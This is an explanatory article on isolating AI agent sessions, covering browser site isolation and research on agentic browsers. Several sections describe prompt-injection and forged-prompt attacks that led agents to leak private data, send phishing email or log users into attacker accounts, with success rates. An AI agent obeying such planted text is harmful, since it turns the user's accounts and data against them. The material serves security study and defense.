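# Compartments for AI agents: how they isolate sessions and how they fail

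## What a compartment is meant to stop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. A session is one run of an agent on a task. During a session, most agents read web pages, emails or files written by strangers, some of whom plant text that the model treats as instructions. This is called prompt injection. An agent that follows the planted instructions acts for the attacker, using the accounts and files of the person who started it.

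Developers train models to ignore planted instructions. They also confine sessions to compartments, environments whose contents should stay out of reach even if an attacker compromises another environment. Most compartments now used for agents (browser processes, browser profiles, sandboxes, virtual machines) are older than agents. Their designers had other threats in mind, which explains much of what these compartments do well and badly with an agent inside.

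### What a session holds

A session has at least a conversation, which includes the user's request, the developer's instructions, and the pages and messages the agent has read so far. It usually has tools, which are functions the model can call to search, send an email or run a command. It also has files, a network connection, and logins, which are passwords, keys or tokens that outside services accept as proof of identity. An attacker may want any of these. For example, an attacker might use the network connection to send out a contract that the user pasted into the conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats every component of an agent as one more place to attack.

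What an agent can access during a session varies a lot. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs on the user's own machine and can reach its files, command line and network. When Anthropic's chat site runs code, it does so on the company's servers, in a container that has no access to the user's files and whose file system lasts for one session. A session's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or use after compromising it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) calls the blast radius of the server-side design minimal. However, the agent on the server can do much less for its user.

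Compartments are meant to limit the damage an agent's failure could do. Anthropic treats this damage as one part of the risk of deploying an agent, and the chance of a failure as the other. The company says training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access.

### Compartments and channels

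Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined complete isolation as a system of "compartments between which no flow of information or control is possible." An agent isolated this way would be unusable, because it has to receive a task and return a result, and it usually has to interact with something outside the compartment too. So every working compartment has channels, paths that carry data or authority in or out, whether or not anyone intended them.

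The classic treatment of channels is two years older. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote and the customer does not trust. Ordinary access control keeps the service away from data the customer never handed over. It is harder to stop the service from passing its owner the data it needs to do the job. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves no evidence.

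Lampson sorts possible leaks by channel. A service can leave data in storage that its owner reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, which the owner has to receive and whose figures can carry a little of the customer's data. Or it can use a covert channel, one that nobody built for communication, such as the load the service puts on the machine. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson dismisses this rule as impractical. The workable substitutes are to confine every untrusted program that a confined program calls, and to let the customer determine what goes into the bill and the other outgoing channels. Lampson also requires that a confined program keep no data from one call to the next.

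Many agents have memory, so they fail that requirement. An email assistant also breaks the rule about outgoing channels by design, since it writes the messages. This changes which leaks matter, because an attacker who can get an agent to send an email has little use for signals hidden in processor load.

The isolation mechanisms come from operating systems and browsers. An operating system runs each program as one or more processes, each with its own memory, which other processes cannot read without permission. A hypervisor runs whole virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and isolates them from one another and from the host computer. Browsers separate origins, which are defined by the scheme, host and port of a web address. *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, says browsers do this to stop the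 operator of a malicious site from interfering with a benign one. They enforce the separation with the same-origin policy, which restricts scripts on one origin from accessing data from another, according to PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)*. Newer browsers add site isolation, which gives each web site its own process.

*Cookies*, the current draft of the standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), describes cookies as state that a server stores in the browser to keep a session going. Most sites use them to remember that someone has logged in.

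### Authority that comes with the place

A browser automatically sends a site's cookies with requests to that site, so any program that drives a logged-in browser has access to the user's accounts without holding a password. Power that a program has merely because of where it runs is called ambient authority. It is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 paper. Under that principle, every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

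*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story of the kind of failure a compartment is meant to stop. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one day a user named it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

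Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the user's permissions, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

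An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences, none of which makes the agent safer. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run. Its authority comes through a chain of people, operators, sub-agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives as a passage in a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to make an explicit request to the compiler. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

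Writers on agent security use Hardy's term "confused deputy" in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the agent has a permission that the person giving the command lacks, as when an employee gets an agent to read out salaries from a database the employee can't access. The invoice payment might not qualify, since the user may well have the right to make payments. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more broadly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition fits personal assistants better, because the user normally owns every account the assistant can reach.

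### Hostile code and steered agents

An attacker can compromise a session by running code inside the compartment or by steering the agent with text. The two call for different defenses. Hostile code needs a flaw in the compartment to do more than the compartment permits, whereas a steered agent can serve the attacker by making ordinary requests with powers it legitimately has.

Designers built most of the older compartments to contain hostile code, because that was the threat they faced. Lampson's service is a program by an untrusted author, a web page carries scripts from whoever runs the site, and a rented virtual machine runs whatever the customer installs. In each case the code may try to access something it has not been given, so it makes sense to check every request against a list of permissions at the compartment's boundary. That check gives the same result for a steered agent as for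 an obedient one, because their requests have the same identity and permission, and often the same destination.

Anthropic has published an example involving its desktop agent Cowork, which ran in a virtual machine that could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could get the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on the same service. The files crossed the boundary set by the network allowlist, but the virtual machine was not breached. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The company reports that, across its products, standard isolation software held up well and the flaws were in the parts Anthropic had built around it.

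Better training reduces steering but doesn't eliminate it. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, which an attacker might make by sending a hundred emails, the figure was 5 to 6%.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query. SQL injection has a proper fix because databases can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy." He advises assuming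 that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and using safeguards that do not depend on a model to limit what those tools can do. This advice supports compartments that restrict what a session can do as well as what it can break into.

The compartment's isolation must still be strong enough to contain hostile code, which is the older threat. Many agents can write and run programs, so an attacker who steers one may get it to run hostile code inside the compartment.

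### Five boundaries in an agent system

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on agent attacks and defenses into five groups, according to the boundary where isolation first fails.

| Boundary | What isolation requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | User input remains a request or data, ranking below the developer's instructions | User content starts to control the agent's rules |
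| Agent and tool | Tools add abilities without taking over decisions | The agent takes a tool's description or output as an instruction |
| Agent and execution | Something can check, delay or block a decision before it has effects | The system carries out model output directly |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message is a limited contribution | Other agents trust the message by default |
| System and environment | Web pages, emails and documents remain observations | Outside content gains the force of a command |

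Data has to cross these boundaries all the time, and Jing and colleagues count a transfer as a violation only when it exceeds the interface's contract, which sets the trust, authority, capability and stored state the interface admits. They classify each failure by its earliest violation and treat everything after that as propagation. The invoice attack therefore belongs to the boundary between system and environment, where an email was treated as a command, even though the money moved several steps later. Jing and colleagues concede that such assignments take judgment.

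A virtual machine mainly protects the boundary between agent and execution. It does not protect the boundary between system and environment, because a poisoned email enters the machine as ordinary input. None of the five boundaries separates one session from the same user's next session. The survey covers that case under poisoned memory and shared state, and it lists recovery from corrupted state among the less systematically studied problems.

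### Counting what an attacker reaches

Suppose an assistant can reach five assets: the user's email, bank account, calendar, code repository and the public web. For simplicity, assume there are five tasks and each needs exactly one asset. The assistant reaches all five assets, including the web, through a connector service that checks a login and forwards the request. Every session has a general tool, such as a command line, that can send the connector any request. An attacker compromises one session, for example by planting text in a calendar invitation.

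| Arrangement | What the compromised session's login opens | Assets reached |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments, one session for everything | All five assets | 5 |
| One session per task, each with its own login | The calendar | 1 |
| One session per task, one login shared by all | All five assets | 5 |

In the last arrangement, the attacker reaches the bank account without crossing the walls between the sessions, which remain intact. The calendar session sends the connector a request for the bank account, the connector forwards it, and the login opens the account. If $L$ is the set of logins a session can use and $A(\ell)$ is the set of assets that login $\ell$ opens, the blast radius is the size of the union of the sets $A(\ell)$ over every $\ell$ in $L$. This expression includes neither the number of sessions nor the strength of the walls between them.

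Some real tasks need more than one asset. Paying an invoice that came by email takes two, so even a well-separated session would score two. The count also gives each asset one point, though an email account that receives the bank's password-reset links is worth more. Finally, the count covers only one compromised session, but a single poisoned page could compromise five sessions that all read it.

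Separate sessions also end, which is a benefit the count leaves out. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a persistent agent that keeps the user's profile and never talks to outsiders, plus a disposable agent for each task that receives only the data the task needs. Planted instructions then disappear with the disposable agent, but any payment it has already made still stands.

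The count returns to five partly because of the general tool. If the calendar session could only read and edit the calendar, a steered agent could not ask for the bank account, and the count would stay at one even with the shared login. If the login is stored in the session, hostile code there could still copy it and present it to the connector directly.

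## Site isolation in web browsers

Web browsers faced a version of this problem long before agents did. A browser holds the user's logins for many sites and runs code from all of them, so a bank may be open in one tab while an untrusted page runs scripts in another. The same-origin policy is meant to keep those scripts away from the bank's page. But the code enforcing it often ran in the same process as the scripts, so an attacker who took over that process could bypass the policy. Site isolation gives each site its own process, so the operating system keeps the sites apart.

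Chrome was the first widely used browser to work this way. Google turned on site isolation for all sites in version 67 on desktop computers, according to the *Site Isolation Design Document* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), three of the engineers who built the feature, describe a five-year effort that added or changed about 450,000 lines of code.

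### Two attackers

Chrome already had a privileged browser process, which manages windows and files, and a set of renderer processes, which draw web pages and run their scripts. Each renderer runs in a sandbox that restricts which files and system functions it can use. The sandbox was meant to stop a malicious page from installing malware, but it did little to protect the user's accounts on other sites, because one renderer could hold pages from several sites. An attacker's page could even load another site into its own process by embedding it in a frame, an area of a page that shows content from a different address.

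Reis and colleagues model two attackers. A renderer exploit attacker uses a bug to bypass the renderer's security checks or run any code inside it. This attacker can read all of the renderer's memory and lie to the browser process, for instance by posing as another site to get its cookies. A memory disclosure attacker cannot lie to the browser process but can read the renderer's memory, including data that the same-origin policy is meant to protect.

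Google began the project to guard against renderer bugs, and then Spectre made it urgent. Spectre is a family of attacks that exploit how processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces that a program can detect by timing its own operations. Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could use these traces to read memory within its own process. Browser makers cannot simply patch Spectre because the attacks need no bug in the browser, and the hardware behavior is unlikely to go away because it makes processors much faster.

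Before adopting site isolation, browser makers made the clocks available to scripts less precise, but this hurt legitimate applications, and attackers could still build their own clocks. They also changed how browsers compile scripts, which slowed some workloads by up to 15% and still missed some variants. Site isolation is meant to keep data worth stealing out of a script's process, because the script may be able to read the entire process.

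### From web address to locked process

Suppose a user has webmail open at mail.example and then visits evil.example, whose page embeds a frame from mail.example.

The browser process works out which site each address belongs to. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain name, so the origin https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com. The browser process then picks or starts a renderer and locks it to the address's site. If the tab later moves to a different site, the browser process replaces the renderer. It also keeps the tab's history, which can include half-completed forms, and gives each renderer only the entries for its own site.

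The browser loads the embedded webmail frame in a renderer locked to mail.example. The renderer for evil.example gets only a proxy, a stand-in for the frame that supports the few interactions the web allows between origins, such as sending a message. Those messages travel through the browser process. A separate process combines the two renderers' output into one picture, so the hostile page cannot read the user's mail off the screen.

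Moving frames from other sites into separate processes was the most disruptive part of the project, because many browser features relied on a whole page being in one process. Even to search a page for a word, the browser process now has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to any of them whether the word appeared in another site's frame.

Frames are only one way another site's data can enter a process. Any page can request an address on another site as if it were an image or a script. If the address is for the user's inbox, the reply won't work as an image, but it would still be in the renderer's memory, where either attacker could read it. Chrome therefore runs its network code outside the renderer and filters out other sites' HTML, JSON and XML, the formats that usually carry private data, unless the other site permits the transfer. Many sites label their files wrongly,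 so the filter also inspects the start of each reply. It blocks less than 1% of replies, whereas a filter that relied on the labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many pages.

These steps are enough against an attacker who can only read memory. If the attacker controls the renderer, the browser process also has to compare each of the renderer's requests for cookies, saved passwords, stored data or permissions such as camera access with the site it locked that renderer to. A working renderer's own checks prevent it from requesting another site's data, so a forbidden request indicates compromise or malfunction, and the browser process can shut the renderer down.

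### Memory, speed and broken pages

Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of site isolation over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without it. All the users had usage reporting turned on.

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
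| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, far less than the number of processes did, because the same work was spread over more, smaller processes. The median renderer used about half as much memory as before. Chrome also saves memory by putting frames from the same site into one process, even when they are in different tabs. To save time, it keeps a spare renderer ready and starts new ones while the network request is still under way. Back and forward navigation slowed the most because those pages often load from the computer's own storage, so there is no network delay during which the renderer can start.

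A single page can increase memory use by much more than these averages. In a laboratory test with one tab open, memory use rose by 89% for a gaming site whose page needed ten processes. Most people keep several tabs open and seldom visit such pages, so the field figures better represent ordinary browsing. An automated session that opens a fresh browser for one page would be more like the laboratory test.

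Site isolation broke few pages. The team received about 20 reports of bugs in the implementation and fixed most of them. Some pages had relied on all their frames updating their layout at the same moment, which is no longer guaranteed when frames run in separate processes. Google kept that change and told developers how to adapt.

### Phones and other browsers

Phones have less memory, and their operating systems discard background processes, so there are fewer chances to share a process. Chrome for Android has therefore isolated only some sites since version 77. Under the current rules in Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome on devices with at least about 2 GB of memory isolates sites that people generally log into, sites where the user has entered a password or signed in through another service, and sites that send a particular security header. The remaining sites share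 unlocked processes. The browser process blocks unlocked processes from accessing isolated sites' data, but sites that share an unlocked process have no such protection from one another.

Chrome does not isolate sites on Android devices with less memory, or on iPhones, where it uses Apple's browser engine, WebKit. Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages, does not isolate sites either. Where Chrome does isolate sites on Android, the protection covers Spectre-type attacks but not fully compromised renderers, according to the design document, while on desktop it covers both. An agent that browses on a phone or inside an app may therefore have much less separation between sites than the same agent on a laptop.

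Mozilla began rolling out site isolation in desktop Firefox in 2021. According to The Hacker News (2021), Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze argued that only the operating system's separation of processes could give the memory protection that Spectre made necessary. Firefox for Android has taken longer. In January 2026, Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026) announced the same safeguards as on desktop, but Mozilla (2026) later said on its user forum that ordinary releases had only the new architecture, with isolation turned off. Users could opt into a trial that isolated "high value" sites, and one user who opted in complained of slowness and battery drain. In September a Mozilla employee said the goal was to make isolation the default. It is unclear whether that has happened. In November a user of version 159 reported that the trial had disappeared from the settings, and Mozilla's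 *161.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026) does not mention isolation.

WebKit, which powers Safari, is further behind. In June 2026 its developers were preparing to run their automated tests as if site isolation were on by default, according to the project's bug tracker entry *Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`* (Jenner, 2026).

### What still shares a process

Google grouped pages by site rather than by origin because older pages relied on changing a setting called document.domain to interact with pages elsewhere on the same site. Up to 13.4% of page loads did this. Pages from mail.example.com and blog.example.com may therefore share a process, even though the same-origin policy separates them. Chromium now ignores changes to document.domain by default unless a site opts out, which removes much of the original reason for grouping by site, but isolating every origin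 is still optional.

Images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites also enter the process by design, because pages have always been allowed to include them from anywhere. Reis and colleagues advise web developers to keep secrets out of scripts and style sheets, and expected at least some images to need better protection. Their filter for HTML, JSON and XML is also a best effort, since it lets a response through when it cannot confirm the format. Chrome has since extended the filter, and Chromium's *Site Isolation* lists PDF files among the protected types.

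Because of this leftover data, Chrome restricts web developers' use of shared memory between scripts. Browsers withdrew this feature after Spectre because it can act as a very precise clock, and site isolation allowed desktop Chrome to restore it. Chrome now offers it only on pages where everything loaded from other origins has explicit permission to be there.

Finally, site isolation assumes that the operating system and processor keep processes apart. Some processor flaws leak data between processes or from the operating system's kernel. Reis and colleagues leave these flaws to processor updates and operating-system fixes, which virtual machines also depend on.

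*Spook.js* (2022), by Agarwal and colleagues, used a Spectre-type attack in Chrome to read data from other pages of the same site, including passwords that a password manager had filled in. The danger is greatest where many people publish under one domain, as at universities and on blogging services. A malicious extension could also read another extension's memory, because Chrome let extensions share a process to save memory. Each process was still locked as designed, but the design relied on the mistaken assumption that everything inside one lock deserved the same trust. Chrome has since given each extension its own process.

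*iLeakage* (2023), by Kim and colleagues, describes an attack on Safari running on Apple's own processors. Safari could put a page in the same process as a window the page had opened, even when the two came from different sites. It relied partly on imprecise clocks to make Spectre-type attacks impractical, but this attack worked without a precise clock and recovered private data such as email contents. Apple's first countermeasure was a setting that moved such windows into separate processes. When the research came out, the setting was off by default, available only on Macs and marked unstable. *iLeakage* supports the judgment of Reis and colleagues, who had rejected imprecise clocks as a defense four years earlier.

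### How often renderers have serious bugs

Site isolation matters partly because it is not rare for attackers to take over a renderer. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) counted 295 Chrome entries from January 2023 to December 2025 in the CVE list, the public catalog of known software flaws. On average, about six a month involved memory corruption, the kind of bug that most often lets an attacker run code. At least one every two months let an attacker run any code inside a renderer.

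The count for 2026 may be higher. A single Chrome update on May 27 contained more than 150 security fixes, according to *CVE-2026-9998 & CVE-2026-9997* (2026), an alert from the mobile security company Talsec. Another round of updates in late September fixed over 100 flaws in Chrome and Firefox combined, according to Arghire's *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (2026). These numbers measure flaws found and fixed, not flaws that attackers have used. Faster discovery could leave attackers fewer flaws to use if users install the updates promptly.

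It is reasonable to plan for a compromised renderer, as the Chromium developers do. If site isolation works, an attacker who takes over the renderer for evil.example gets that site's data and any unprotected material that has entered the process. To get further, the attacker usually needs a second flaw that allows escape from the sandbox. The May update fixed two such flaws. Talsec knew of no attacks that used them, and exploiting either one required a separate renderer bug.

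### Checks outside the renderer

Site isolation has held up best where the browser process makes the decision itself. Reis and colleagues examined which of the protections that web developers rely on would survive an attacker in full control of a renderer. As of Chrome 76, the protections for cookies, saved passwords, stored data, camera and location permissions, and messages between sites all held, because the browser process checked each request against the renderer's lock. Among those that failed was a site's ability to forbid an embedded frame from opening new windows. The renderer enforced that rule on itself, so a compromised renderer could ignore it. Since version 127, desktop Chrome has put these restricted frames in separate processes.

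From 2014 to 2018, Chrome received 94 reports of bugs that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read another origin's documents. Site isolation blocks such attacks between sites even when the bug remains. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before site isolation launched and two in the six months after, though these numbers are small and researchers may have turned to other targets. Among the bugs reported after the launch, 14 exposed images or media from other sites, which Chrome had never isolated, and five used timing signals that work across processes.

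Other bugs caused the browser process itself to make wrong decisions. One led Chrome to put a hostile page in the same process as its victim. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Nasko Oskov, one of the engineers, described further bypasses that Google had fixed in payment handlers, offline storage and network connections. A compromised renderer can exploit any one of a browser's hundreds of features if the browser process fails to check that feature's requests properly.

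Browser extensions posed a harder problem because many insert a script into the pages a user visits, and that script runs in the page's own renderer. In 2019 the script could still request data from any site the extension had permission to read, which was often every site. An attacker who controlled the renderer could forge the same request, and the browser process could not distinguish the two. Google responded by requiring such requests to come from the extension's own process, which the attacker did not control. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in browser agents, which must read across sites to do their work.

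## Browser agents that work across sites

A browser agent often has to read one site and act on another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the agent to email a summary of the article. The agent reads the article, gets a summary from a language model and types it into a new message. Site isolation works as designed throughout, but the agent can use both pages, so anyone who can steer the agent from the news site can use it to reach the mailbox.

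The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it does not stop people from copying text from one site and pasting it into another. A browser agent clicks and types in the user's place, so it can do the same. The browser cannot distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one the agent made because it followed planted instructions.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that data can cross between sites this way even without an attacker. The researchers tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, on pages that contained a frame with private information from another site. The user asked the agent to summarize the page and enter the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied the other site's data into the page in every run, whichever model it used. It was arguably doing what the user asked, but a user may not know that part of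 a page comes from another site. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

### What seven products let their agents reach

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built simple web pages that each named different animals a fictional Alice liked, then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If horses appeared only in a frame from another site and the agent included them in its answer, it had read the frame. Similar tests covered other tabs, text the user had typed, and whether the agent would fill in forms. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the researchers counted a single success as a yes and repeated failed requests at least three times.

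| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Enters text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
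| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An attacker who wants to steal data across sites needs an agent that can read the data in one place and write it in another. Four products could do both: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

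Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft on OpenAI's Atlas browser. Planted text on their test page got the agent to copy the contents of another site's frame into the page. The theft also worked in reverse, with a frame taking data from the page around it. This is more worrying because many ads are frames, and a hostile ad could take text from the webmail page that displays it. Stealing from a frame is harder in practice because sites with private data often block other sites from loading them in frames, where browsers may also withhold the user's cookies.

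The researchers had no working prompt injection for the other three products, whose agents refused simple instructions on a test page. They were studying what would protect the user if an injection did succeed, and found that little would in these products. The separation between origins had become only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This is a much weaker guarantee than site isolation gives, because the browser process applies the same rule to every request, while a model that refuses one wording of an instruction may accept another, and an attacker can keep trying.

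The same weakness could let a hostile page act on other sites, for example by getting the agent to submit a form there. Claude for Chrome carries an extra risk because it is an extension that can run its own scripts inside any page. In one test, it followed instructions inside a frame to change the surrounding page, although a person had to confirm the action first. In a Q&A for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude for Chrome.

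Firefox AI Mode had the most restrictive design. When the user clicks a button to summarize a page, Firefox sends the chatbot the page's own text but not its frames. The agents in Brave and Edge did not read frames or enter text either. Edge's agent did read tabs from several sites without asking the user, but it apparently had no way to write what it read into a hostile page. The tests could not always establish whether an agent lacked an ability or declined to use it, and a better prompt might overcome a refusal. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research.

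Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington.

### How often planted text works

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure something Roesner and Kohlbrenner had left unanswered. It imitates ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and five services where an attacker could plant text, including Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a task involving private data on one site and then an ordinary task on a page with planted text. A run counted as a leak only if the exact data the attacker wanted appeared on that page.

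Atlas, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. It did worst on Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, leaking the data in 29 of 30 runs. Comet, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. The researchers wrote the planted text for these two products by hand. On the open-source agents, they also tried text that another model had refined over many attempts, and this text generally worked more often.

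These rates apply to an agent that already had the private data in its conversation. Starting a new session between the two tasks would have removed the data from the conversation, though not necessarily from any memory the agent keeps between sessions. The user would still have been logged in, so planted text could have sent the agent back to the private site to fetch the data.

### Forged requests from a compromised renderer

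An attacker who controls a renderer may not need to persuade the model. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions, including Sider, which has about 6 million users. They assumed that the agent visits a hostile page, which uses a browser bug to take over its own renderer. In an ordinary browser, that attacker would usually need a second bug to reach other sites' data.

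The nine products have similar designs. The user types a request into a panel, which passes it to a trusted background process. That process queries the language model and carries out the resulting actions. In the extensions and BrowserOS, a small script inside each web page reads the page, operates its controls, and exchanges messages with the trusted process. As with other extensions, an attacker who takes over the page's renderer can also exchange messages with that process.

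Lee and colleagues used this position for two attacks. In prompt forging, the compromised renderer sends a message in the format the panel uses, and the trusted process handles the attacker's text as a request from the user. Training a model to distrust web pages offers little protection, because the text does not reach the model as part of a web page. Prompt forging worked on eight of the nine products. The exception was WebPilot, which only reads and summarizes pages and so had no risky actions to trigger.

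An attacker could do the most with Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, because their agents could open sites, click buttons and enter text. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a conference submission site where the user was logged in and sent the attacker the abstract of the user's paper. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account, using details from the user's earlier chats to make it convincing.

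The other attack, storage theft, worked on all nine. Chrome lets an extension's page scripts read the extension's stored data by default, so a compromised renderer could request the data too. Depending on the product, the attacker could get the user's name, email address, chat history or API key, which lets its holder use the model service at the user's expense. HARPA AI used a storage system that page scripts cannot open directly, but it also had a message channel that fetched the data for them.

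Lee and colleagues attribute the attacks to the products' failure to check that a prompt came from the user's panel and to restrict access to stored data by the origin of the requesting process. Browser developers have a rule that a privileged component must validate every message from a less privileged one, according to the browser-security survey *SoK* (2026). Chrome's browser process labels messages between an extension's parts with the sender's true origin, which a compromised renderer cannot alter. The extensions could have used that label to reject the forged prompts.

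The study gives four guidelines for developers:

1. Accept user prompts only from the panel, and check the sender's origin each time.
2. Close the agent's storage to scripts that run in web pages.
3. Give those scripts only the data they need. A display setting is harmless, but Sider gave its page scripts the API key so that they could test whether a model was available.
4. Keep planted text on web pages from overriding the user's prompt.

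The first three are ordinary engineering, but the fourth is harder. Lee and colleagues kept page content away from the model that plans the task and had another model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. On 100 tasks, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 89% to zero for BrowserOS and from 52% to zero for Nanobrowser. BrowserOS's task completion rate also fell, from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's barely changed. The test was fairly easy for the defense because the planted text asked for only one action, and the researchers had adapted it to get past the browsers' existing protections, not the new checking model.

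Anthropic's Chrome extension had a flaw much like the first root cause. It accepted messages from too many addresses, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. An attacker who could run a script on one particular Anthropic subdomain could give Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. The security company Koi reported the problem in December 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in January 2026 by strictly checking the sender's origin, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

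### Four trust zones and four violations

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, gives a more general account of how these failures are related. It divides a typical browser agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model. The browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each counting as a separate zone. The external network is everything else, including hostile pages and documents.

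Every tool an agent has moves data between zones. Trail of Bits defines four violations according to where the data goes:

| Violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted content enters the chat | The agent reads a hostile page or PDF |
| Context in | A site's private data enters the chat | The agent opens the user's inbox |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat changes the user's state in the browser | The agent logs the user into an account |
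| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent contacts an outside server |

An injection alone can make an agent give false answers. The firm got one agent to name the wrong person as the first to walk on the moon. Combined with context out, an injection can leak the conversation. If the agent can also bring in private data from sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can steal that data too. The firm also combined an injection with reverse context in to make an agent log the user into an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then enter private information.

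Counting context in and context out explains why ordinary features become dangerous together. A user may want the agent to read the inbox, which brings context in, and to look things up on the web, which sends context out. A developer who reviews each tool separately could approve both and still end up with an agent that can send the inbox to a stranger.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older ones. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to display text that the browser runs as a script with the site's authority. Prompt injection similarly causes text that should be data to be treated as instructions. The firm demonstrated this with a direct message on Instagram. When the recipient asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. Any site that displays text from other users has the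 same exposure. The attack stayed within one origin, so even a perfect barrier between sites would not have kept the planted text away from the private messages.

In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send another site a request with the user's cookies attached. Many browser agents also use the user's cookies when they fetch a page, so text planted on one site can get them to retrieve private data from another. The agent attack is worse in one respect, because the agent reads the other site's reply and can pass it on, while the same-origin policy usually stops a forger from reading it.

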